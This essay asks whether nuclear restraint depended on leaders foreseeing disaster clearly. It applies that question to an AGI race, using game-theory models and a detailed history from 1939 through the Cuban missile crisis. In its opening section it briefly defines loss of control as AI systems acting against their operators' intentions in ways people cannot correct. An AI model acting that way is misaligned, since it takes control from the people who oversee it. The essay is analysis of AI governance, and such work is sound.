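# Nuclear Restraint and Uncertain AI Harms: Does Caution Depend on Seeing the Disaster Clearly?

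## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although rival states have kept thousands of them through a long series of crises. Many scholars explain this by saying that leaders can plainly see the results of a nuclear war before anyone starts one. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who once ran American non-proliferation policy, recalls in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) that he likened the weapons to a crystal ball for that reason. The possible harms of artificial intelligence, by contrast, are spread out, disputed and slow to appear, so leaders who were careful with the bomb may have less to be careful about with AI, or may feel that they do.

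Suppose each of two rival governments is considering a step that would give it an advantage but might bring disaster on both. If the step is a nuclear strike during a border war, each government knows roughly what a city looks like afterwards, knows that its rival knows this too, and expects its own cities to be hit next. If the step is releasing an AI system far more capable than anything the rival has, some advisers warn that the system could help terrorists make a pathogen or escape its makers' control, while others, just as well qualified, think neither is likely. The harm might take years to appear, and the rival's system might cause it anyway, but the advantage is easy to describe. If governments hold back from a nuclear strike because they can picture the disaster, they have much less reason to hold back from releasing the AI system.

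Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems and the more capable ones that people expect to follow them. Comparisons with the bomb most often concern two of its dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm by people who have the system, such as attacks on computer networks or work on biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote from research published before December 2025, cyberattacks and AI-made fraud are already well documented, while the case for dangers from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, also finds that evidence and severity vary by risk. Governments therefore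 face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may let the harm happen first.

### Four links

The argument that foresight produces caution is a chain:

1. The consequences of a step are clear beforehand.
2. Leaders know them, and know that their rivals know them.
3. Leaders expect to suffer them.
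4. So leaders avoid steps that risk bringing them about.

Impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad a disaster would be, and threshold uncertainty means not knowing at what point it begins. A government faces impact uncertainty if it is sure that its harvests will collapse once warming passes two degrees but doesn't know whether it would lose a tenth of them or half. It faces threshold uncertainty if it is sure of losing half but doesn't know whether the collapse comes at two degrees or three. The distinction matters because, in the laboratory game reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players still cooperated when the impact was uncertain but not when the threshold was.

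Nuclear weapons left a good deal of both kinds of doubt. Nobody could say how many people a war between the superpowers would kill, or which move in a crisis would start one. Yet the doubt about what would start a war seems to have made leaders more careful. Nye, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, counts the chance of stumbling into nuclear war as part of what deters leaders. This probably works only because nuclear war would so clearly be terrible.

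Under ambiguity, people do not know even the probabilities. Drawing a ball from a bag known to be half red and half white is a risk, while drawing from a bag whose mix is unknown involves ambiguity. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight (1921) and note that, since Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961, experimenters have typically found that people dislike unknown odds. That dislike does not settle what a government will do about AI, because racing ahead and falling behind both carry unknown odds, and a nervous leader could try to avoid either.

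The link about knowledge requires each side to have good intelligence and to be confident that the other has drawn the same conclusion. Game theory explains why. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a coordination game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, show how a single race can be either game. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

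Their model has two countries, and each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets to AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, each loses *c* because of the added danger. When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* on average, compared with keeping to the baseline itself.

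Which game the two countries are in can depend entirely on how bad they think the disaster would be. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the slower country has a one in four chance of coming first. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. If both countries put the shared harm at 10, each accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both put it at 30, each would rather stay at the baseline as long as the other does, and they are in a coordination game.

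This is a clear explanation of why seeing the danger might matter, but it has two limitations. First, mutual acceleration is also stable in the coordination game, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too, however frightened it is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs some means of sharing information and checking on each other. Second, the game assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. That was a fair simplification for people who had all seen photographs of Hiroshima, but with AI, differences in information and in views of the risks are most of the problem.

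Deterrence relies on exposure, the expectation that leaders will suffer the consequences themselves. It means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose too much from it. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A leader who believed that a surprise attack would destroy the enemy's whole arsenal could foresee the results perfectly and still order it, because others would suffer them. Leaders can't count on destroying the whole arsenal when some of the missiles are on submarines, and Nye judges that the oceans are still opaque enough to hide them. AI has no obvious equivalent. A misused system may do its damage far from the country that built it, and a developer who trusts its own safety work can believe that only careless competitors cause catastrophes.

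Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the last link, that people steer away from a disaster they expect to be caught in, can fail in a race. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly all of the prize, but if the system turns out to be uncontrollable, both players are ruined, whoever deployed it. The loss from ruin therefore counts equally against deploying now and waiting, so making the disaster bigger does nothing to slow the race. Tan finds that a bigger disaster even widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

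The cancellation holds only if the rival is going ahead regardless, and Tan says that the race is already under way and that the opponent accelerates by default. The same thing happens in one case of the RAND model. If a country is accelerating, its rival bears the cost *c* whether or not the rival accelerates too. If the country is holding back, the rival bears *c* only if it accelerates itself, so the size of *c* matters a great deal. The two papers therefore differ mainly over what each side believes the other will do. Nuclear rivals in a crisis could usually believe that no missiles had been launched yet and that holding fire would help to keep it that way.

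### Use, escalation and building

Restraint means choosing not to do something that would bring an advantage. A state can decline to build a weapon, or decline to use one it has. It can also decline to escalate a dispute to a more dangerous level, for instance by letting a provocation pass without shooting back.

The record of nuclear restraint is much stronger on use and escalation than on building. During the decades when neither superpower fired a nuclear weapon at anyone, the world's stock of warheads rose to about fifty thousand. It now stands at roughly thirteen thousand, by Nye's figures, and the countries that own them are still modernising them. There was some restraint in building. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be twenty nuclear-armed states within a decade, and sixty years later there were nine. But most of the countries that did not build weapons were not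 the leading rivals, who could see the disaster best.

Most proposals about AI ask for restraint in building, meaning that a government or company would stop short of a certain capability or slow down on the way to it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, uses invented numbers to show why success in one kind of restraint need not carry over to another. In its example, building a nuclear arsenal costs 1, and a country that gets one before its rival can take 2 from that rival. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation, but it loses somewhat less than if it had waited to be hit. The table shows one side's payoff in each case.

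| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |
| Do not strike | 0 | −5 |
| Strike | −2 | −4 |

The decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. The decision to strike is a coordination game because a country does better by striking only if its rival is about to strike, and a perfectly secure second strike would remove even that temptation. Given these numbers, two countries with the same leaders and the same horror of nuclear war would build the weapons and then never use them, which is roughly what happened.

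Some people conclude that the nuclear precedent is useless for AI. The essay quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who points out that a state can own nuclear weapons without using them. On the safety advocates' own view, he says, this is not true of AGI: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If so, a state could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded. Ash thinks mutual restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent.

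The essay accepts that building and using may be one act, but disputes the 50 per cent threshold, which is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make not building the better choice for each side, provided that the other also refrains. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how heavily the result depends on the estimates. Two governments that agree about the technology but disagree about how bad or how likely the worst case is can be playing different strategic games without knowing it.

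It is hard to prove that foresight produced even the restraint in using nuclear weapons. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Nye compared the problem to putting a "No Elephants" sign on the front door. The absence of elephants shows that the sign worked only if literate elephants were likely to come in. Leaders may have had little reason to use the weapons, or they may have been following a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using them is illegitimate regardless of any fear of retaliation. Either would have produced the same restraint.

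### How scholars use the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that explicitly take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some study the early years, when physicists first tried to control or prevent the bomb. Others borrow deterrence theory or look for a model for international institutions, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A newer group draws on the safety rules for nuclear power plants.

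Hatz collects substantial objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI runs through the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies do most of the AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. Several of the reviewed works also remark that AI has nothing like the international consensus on danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is the clarity problem again. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without being close, because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. That is fair, but the sample was bound to favor this conclusion. Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation for AI, so the 43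 works would not include one by a scholar who considered the analogy and dropped it.

One study in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, bears directly on restraint in building. It examines the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found that both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability between them would look like.

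## 1939 to 1961: leaders learn what nuclear weapons do, and build them anyway

When the Second World War began, physicists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. They did not know how much damage it would do or who would get it first, but Britain and the United States tried to build one anyway. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that fear of a German bomb drove both projects. Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort, so for three years the Manhattan Project, the American programme, had little competition from Germany.

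The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to hold the work back by urging his colleagues to keep their research on splitting atoms secret. He had limited or ambiguous success, according to a 2015 study by Katja Grace that Hatz summarises. Szilárd later worked on the bomb himself.

Some of the people involved foresaw the danger. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, by the arms-control writer Michael Krepon, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised President Truman in April 1945 that with such a weapon "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". That June a group of scientists in Chicago, including Szilárd, predicted that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They wanted the weapon demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought nobody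 would trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then suddenly dropped it on a city. Stimson's advisers were not persuaded, since their job was to end the war quickly.

So several people in charge understood the general danger and went ahead, but they knew much less about the specific effects. Krepon notes that most of the bomb's makers had concentrated on the blast, and that the firestorms and widespread radiation surprised them.

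Truman saw photographs of Hiroshima's ruins within forty-eight hours of the bombing. Until then he may have believed, as he said in public, that he had approved an attack on a military target. The attack on Nagasaki was already under way, but after it he ordered a halt and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. This is what the crystal ball argument predicts a leader will do after seeing the results. His resolve was easy to keep at first, though, because, as the journalist Fred Kaplan points out in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, Japan surrendered before a third bomb was ready.

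### The attempt to hand the bomb over

For about a year after Hiroshima, US officials seriously discussed giving up their atomic bombs, which no other country had. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied those discussions for possible lessons about AI and other dangerous technologies. They conclude that proposals that would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to have broken down. The bomb shocked people, many of whom expected the next big war to wipe out cities and kill millions. But a catastrophic war had also just ended, governments were setting up the United Nations, and the bomb's physicists had become famous overnight and organised themselves to lobby. Nobody can say how far such proposals would have gone if the shock of the bomb had been the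 only factor, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have only one case.

The most detailed proposal came in March 1946, from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, led the committee's consultants. They thought inspections alone would not work, so they wanted a United Nations body to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could serve a weapons programme. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

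Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that June (quoted in Williams 2005). He had rewritten the plan to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Americans would have learned a great deal about the Soviet programme before giving up much themselves. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months and that each country punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

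Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States which sites to bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and he doesn't seem to have feared either the bomb's effects or a race. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, after Soviet policy hardened and a spy scandal frightened the American public. From then on both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda.

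Complacency also played a part. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium ore, and because he kept that effort secret, few people could challenge his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe list a handful of very different circumstances in which control might have succeeded, including one in which policymakers had far more foresight about a nuclear arms race.

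American leaders could picture the result of using nuclear weapons much better than the result of building more, which qualifies the crystal ball argument. They had seen what one bomb did to a city, but Krepon says that no one at the outset came close to predicting a world with thousands of bombs on each side.

In a book extract on Barnes & Noble's website, Kaplan writes that Truman decided soon after Hiroshima to build no more atomic bombs. If so, the decision didn't last. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American programme continued unhindered throughout the negotiations.

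### The hydrogen bomb and a shared fear

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five months later Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. Jensen (2021) quotes Truman as saying that America had to make the bomb, "though no one wants to use it", because it needed bargaining power with the Soviets. He evidently saw no contradiction in choosing restraint in use while rejecting restraint in building. Krepon describes two competing fears in those years, fear of the bomb and fear of being at a disadvantage without it. Most officials considered competing dangerous, but less dangerous than not competing.

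The first full test, in November 1952, yielded ten megatons, equal to ten million tons of ordinary explosive. In March 1954 the American Castle Bravo test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific yielded fifteen megatons, more than a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its radioactive dust, or fallout, came down on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, so people could see that the harm spread beyond the target. The tests shocked the public around the world and strengthened the movements against nuclear weapons.

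Leaders were shaken too, and Holloway has good sources for what they said at the time. Eisenhower received a report on the 1952 test after his election as president, and said in his inaugural address that science seemed ready to grant "the power to erase human life from this planet". Winston Churchill, again British prime minister, read an account of the same test and wrote to Eisenhower on 9 March 1954, in a letter included in their published correspondence. He had heard that if four or five of the new bombs were dropped on London, "several million people would certainly be obliterated". Three days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization", and *Izvestiia* printed the speech the next day.

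In July 1955 American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva. According to the American diplomatic record, Eisenhower said over dinner that a country using these weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself", and that the winds would spread the destruction across the Northern Hemisphere. Anthony Eden, Churchill's successor, wrote in his memoirs that everyone there had learned that nobody wanted war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, recalled going home encouraged, having realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". Both men were writing years later, when they knew no war had followed. Khrushchev's remark to an American official in April 1956, that nearly everyone knew war was unacceptable, is better evidence.

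Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the unacceptability of nuclear war had become "common knowledge" among the people who could order one. He means that each of them knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. The crystal ball argument depends on this shared knowledge, which took ten years after Hiroshima and a much bigger bomb to establish. Jensen reports that even Churchill, who had come to think the new weapons unusable, found some hope in the "element of equality" between the two sides.

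Military planners, by contrast, talked about winning. The chief of the Soviet general staff said in 1960 that a third world war would end in the victory of communism, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the most senior American officer, told President Kennedy in 1961 that his war plan "should permit the United States to prevail". Khrushchev had attacked Malenkov for the remark about civilization, though he later said much the same in private.

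### Why the arsenals kept growing

None of this slowed the building. The figures below come from Zaidi and Dafoe for 1947 and 1949, and otherwise from Holloway.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | 2 | none |
| 1947 | fewer than 20 | none |
| 1949 | more than 100 | plutonium for 3 by the end of December |
| 1950 | 369 | a handful |
| 1962 | over 27,000 | about 3,300 |

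The American stockpile doubled roughly every two years between 1950 and 1962. Other countries also went ahead despite knowing the danger. In December 1954, nine months after Castle Bravo, France's government decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, three years after Churchill's letter about London. The British had seen the danger as clearly as anyone, but they remembered standing almost alone against Germany, and they feared that the Americans, who were harder to hit, might rashly start a war. The French wanted a say in decisions about their own survival.

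Eisenhower also had a financial reason to rely on nuclear weapons. The American defence budget had tripled between 1950 and 1953, and he thought it was damaging the economy. Threatening nuclear retaliation was cheaper than keeping large armies, so his policy of October 1953 was that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

Leaders on each side also knew what the weapons could do but not how many the other side had. The Soviet government hid its forces and boasted about them. In 1955 American air force intelligence predicted that Soviet bombers would soon greatly outnumber American ones, and after the Soviet satellite Sputnik went up in 1957 many Americans feared a "missile gap". Eisenhower was sceptical because he had seen photographs from spy planes. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that America was ahead,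 but fear of the Soviet arsenal had already raised American military spending. More vivid knowledge of the bomb's effects could not have removed that fear and may well have made it worse, since falling behind looked more frightening the more each bomb could destroy.

Kaplan describes another cause of the buildup that had little to do with the Soviet Union. A planning staff at the Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force that ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, searched for every plausible target and assigned weapons to each, so more targets justified more weapons. The planners also set a minimum chance of destroying each target, as high as 97 per cent for the most important. If one weapon has a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target, two have a 94 per cent chance and three have 98 per cent, so raising the requirement from 75 to 97 per cent triples the number of weapons needed.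 The planners made these choices in secret, without involving officials in Washington, and the Pentagon and Congress routinely approved the resulting requests for weapons.

The result was the war plan of 1960, the first to combine the targets of all the armed services. Kaplan puts the full force at 3,423 weapons with a combined yield of 7,847 megatons, or about 580,000 Hiroshima bombs. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives only 2,164 megatons, from 1,459 bombs on 654 targets, almost certainly counting only the part of the force that could leave at short notice. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a secret memorandum by the government adviser Carl Kaysen, puts that part at almost 1,500 weapons and the full force at about 3,400. Kaplan says the plan was to strike first if Soviet forces invaded American allies without using nuclear weapons, but Kaysen called it essentially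 a second-strike plan, a response to attack.

Both versions covered China, which had no nuclear weapons until 1964. According to *335 Million Dead* (2019), the smaller attack would have hit forty-nine Chinese cities and the larger one seventy-eight. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes an air force study from some years earlier that listed more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China, with "population" among the targets in Moscow and Leningrad.

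When officials asked how many people would die, the Strategic Air Command answered 275 million, according to Kaplan. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that the full attack would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives that as 108 million people, although 54 per cent of the population it cites, 217 million, would be 117 million. The Chiefs also estimated that the attack would kill about 104 million Chinese and more than two and a half million Poles, who were included because the Soviets had put air defences in Poland.

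It's harder to establish what presidents saw. The Chiefs wrote that report to help Kennedy's national security adviser answer questions from Dean Acheson, by then an outside adviser, not to brief Kennedy. Kennedy had probably heard something, because in January 1962 he asked for details about Poland. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, heard about the war plan within days of taking office and was appalled. He ordered the Strategic Air Command to add smaller attacks to it. In these years, such knowledge usually made civilian leaders want other ways to use the weapons, or reasons never to use them, but it did not lead them to own fewer.

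This period offers very little support for the crystal ball argument as an explanation of restraint in building nuclear weapons. Governments came closest to such restraint in 1946, when they knew least about the weapons, had no arsenals to protect and had just come through a terrible war. In 1955, everyone at Geneva understood what a hydrogen bomb could do, but they reached no major agreement.

### Using the weapons, and threatening to

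Leaders were far more restrained in using nuclear weapons than in building them, although foreseeing the danger could also be a reason to attack. While only the United States had the bomb, generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war, reasoning that a later war between two nuclear powers would be infinitely worse. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Washington did not attack. The public was tired of war, and the fighting would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and probably put much of Europe under Soviet occupation. Officials also believed that they had plenty of time. This ignorance contributed to their restraint, as Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that news of how close the Soviet programme was might have become the occasion for a war.

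The Korean War tested Truman's restraint more than August 1945 had. Chinese troops drove the Americans back in late 1950, and he still did not use the bomb. In public he gave a moral reason, saying that it "should not be used on innocent men, women and children." Krepon thinks that the Hiroshima photographs may have contributed, which is plausible but hard to prove. Holloway lists more practical obstacles: Korea had few good targets, bombing China might have widened the war, the NATO allies were strongly opposed, and using the bomb against Asians a second time would have damaged America's position in Asia. Fear of a Soviet nuclear attack on American cities can explain only a little of Truman's restraint, because the Soviet Union had so few bombs.

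Eisenhower did not share Truman's reluctance at first. In March 1953 he told his advisers that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. He considered using them during the crises over Indochina in 1954 and over islands held by the Chinese Nationalists in 1955 and 1958. Holloway judges that he meant his threats over the islands. Each crisis passed without his having to decide, so luck and the Chinese government's choices were part of the reason no one used nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1961. Still, Eisenhower had seen the reports on the hydrogen bomb, and he never treated nuclear weapons as ordinary ones, although he wanted to.

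Escalation is the most awkward case, because leaders used their shared fear of war to put pressure on each other. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missile attacks that he could not have carried out. They withdrew from Egypt mainly because of American pressure, but he credited his threats. "I think the people with the strongest nerves will be the winners," he said in 1958, according to a book that the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal published twenty years later. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave Berlin. He expected Eisenhower to give way because he knew that Eisenhower dreaded a nuclear war, but Eisenhower knew that Khrushchev dreaded one too, and so stood firm.

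Khrushchev let the deadline pass, tried again with Kennedy in June 1961, and settled in August for building the Berlin Wall. Kennedy meanwhile had his advisers explore a limited first strike on the Soviet nuclear forces, though the Joint Chiefs estimated that June that even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of those forces. Neither man could expect to escape the consequences of a nuclear war, and both stopped well short of fighting. But seeing those consequences clearly had not kept them from starting or prolonging the confrontation, and it was part of what made the confrontation attractive to Khrushchev.

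Khrushchev's colleagues thought he had been reckless over Berlin. When they removed him in 1964, one of them drafted a harsh indictment to be read out if he refused to go. It said that the leadership contained no "such fools as think it necessary to fight" for a free city of Berlin, and that the Americans had not been frightened. Khrushchev had instead concluded from his setbacks there that he needed to put more pressure on the United States, and in May 1962 he decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba.

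## 1962 to 1979: the Cuban missile crisis and the agreements after it

Soviet ships carried the missiles to Cuba in secret. American spy planes photographed the launch sites in mid-October, and on 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery on television and said the navy would stop ships bringing more weapons. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best test of the crystal ball argument. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew by then what a hydrogen bomb could do, and both thought war might be days away. Historians know a good deal about what they were thinking because Kennedy secretly taped meetings with his advisers, and Soviet documents and veterans have since revealed much about the Soviet side.

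### Choosing the slower step

Most of Kennedy's advisers had pushed him to bomb the missile sites and then invade, his aide Theodore Sorensen recalled at an event covered by the Harvard Gazette (2007). Kennedy chose a blockade, which put off any shooting and left Khrushchev to decide how to respond. Soviet ships carrying more missile equipment began turning back on 25 October, but the blockade did not remove the launchers already in Cuba. By 27 October all twenty-four could fire, according to a report by the Soviet missile commander published by the National Security Archive (2013).

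In a private letter to Kennedy on 26 October, published as *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) came close to stating the crystal ball argument. He wrote that each country would suffer whatever it did to the other, and that he thought Kennedy understood this as well as he did. Only "lunatics or suicides" would attack, he wrote. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two of them were pulling so tight that soon neither could untie it. If Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, he added, Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay there. Khrushchev was bargaining, and he had spent years exploiting the other side's fear of war. He would have written much the same whether or not he was frightened, so his later actions are better evidence of whether he was.

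The next morning Moscow broadcast a public letter demanding that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Bundy and Blight (1987), in *October 27, 1962*, published the transcripts of that day's White House meetings. McGeorge Bundy had been Kennedy's national security adviser and had a reputation to protect, but the transcripts do not flatter everyone. Kennedy said at once that most people would see "a very fair trade", since he had wanted to withdraw the Jupiters the year before anyway. Nearly everyone else objected that the Turks and the other NATO allies would feel betrayed. They persuaded him to accept the offer in the private letter and ignore the public one, though he expected Khrushchev to raise the missiles in Turkey again.

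Kennedy and his advisers then learned that a missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs had already recommended a massive air strike by Monday the 29th, followed by an invasion. One official argued that a Russian crew would not have fired by accident, and for a while the group seemed ready to destroy the missile site at dawn. By evening Kennedy had decided to hold back, but only for about a day and a half. Reconnaissance planes would fly again on Sunday without shooting back. If they came under fire and Moscow had still not answered, he would consider destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. He also agreed to call up the transport squadrons that an invasion would need.

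While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara told the others what would happen if diplomacy failed. The United States would have to attack Cuba. The Soviet Union would then probably attack the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond, at least by hitting Soviet ships or naval bases in the Black Sea. McNamara called this "damned dangerous" and wanted to disarm the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, in that case, they didn't just trade the missiles.

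Bundy and Blight remark that McNamara's account brought nuclear war to the centre of the discussion for the first time. Until then the talk had been mostly about allies, wording and reconnaissance flights, which is awkward for the crystal ball argument. Perhaps the danger was too obvious to mention. But McNamara described a series of steps, each of which a reasonable government would feel obliged to take, and his listeners seem to have found that more alarming than anything else they heard that day. He did not describe ruined cities.

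Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took the same reasoning to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that Kennedy warned him that returning fire over Cuba would start a chain reaction that would kill millions of Americans and Russians. Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy said that if this was the only obstacle, the president could remove the Jupiter missiles there in four or five months, as long as nobody mentioned it in public. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles.

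The Kennedys kept their understanding with the Soviets secret. Within hours the president had telephoned three of his predecessors and misled them about the settlement, according to the History News Network, and a few days later Robert Kennedy handed back a Soviet letter that put the understanding in writing. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) questions whether there was a trade. The ambassador's cable shows fairly clearly that Robert Kennedy made a concession, but less clearly that Khrushchev needed it. In any case, the secrecy distorted what people could learn from the crisis, and for decades those who studied it could conclude that firmness alone had won it.

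Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done on the Monday. Bundy and Blight guess at the end of their commentary that he would have tightened the blockade or traded the missiles, but "would not go to war". Sorensen agreed that Kennedy was determined to avoid nuclear war, but conceded in a talk preserved by Nebraska Newspapers (1999) that this position might have become untenable if the crisis had dragged on.

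### One chance in three

Nye writes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, though he did not necessarily mean unlimited nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette attributes the same range to historians looking back, along with a figure of 100 million deaths, so the range is not a precise record of what Kennedy believed during the crisis.

Even if only one such war in ten would have become an all-out nuclear exchange, Kennedy was still accepting a very large risk of that exchange, between one in thirty and one in twenty. He could have removed most of the immediate danger by tolerating the missiles in Cuba, as the Soviet Union tolerated the American ones in Turkey, but he evidently thought that giving way would be dangerous too.

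Foresight made Kennedy look for the least dangerous way of getting what he wanted, and made him willing to give up the Jupiter missiles in exchange, but he still took steps that risked nuclear war. Khrushchev had also accepted a large risk by sending missiles to Cuba. Probably neither man was working from a calculation. When American and Soviet participants met in Moscow in 1989, none of them could say what risk of nuclear war would have been acceptable, as one of those present wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1989).

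### Why a few Soviet weapons were enough

The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1961 it had 185 intercontinental missiles, while American intelligence could find only four Soviet ones in place (The American Prospect, 1994). If leaders became bolder when they could win a nuclear exchange, this advantage should have emboldened Kennedy.

Nye's *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) cites Bundy's last book for the view that a few Soviet bombs deterred Kennedy anyway. Strategists call this existential deterrence, meaning caution caused by the mere existence of weapons that might be used, without any precise threat. Nye got the same impression from interviews with participants at Harvard twenty-five years after the crisis. He writes that Kennedy was deterred by "even the slightest prospect of nuclear war", which seems inconsistent with the odds above unless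 it means that Kennedy would not order an attack.

By the 1980s, Bundy and McNamara had both argued publicly against relying so heavily on nuclear weapons, and those opinions may have influenced their memories of the crisis. The tapes are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. McNamara assumed that Moscow would retaliate somewhere in Europe despite the American nuclear lead. That lead could still have mattered to Khrushchev, who gave up more, and did so publicly. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so nobody can separate the effect of its nuclear lead from that of its ships and aircraft.

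### What neither leader could see

American officials assumed that the big missiles in Cuba had warheads, but they didn't know about 98 smaller warheads, which the National Security Archive describes. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, twelve for short-range rockets and six for bombers. American analysts mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences. Troops in the invasion the Joint Chiefs recommended might therefore have faced nuclear weapons, which could also reach the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

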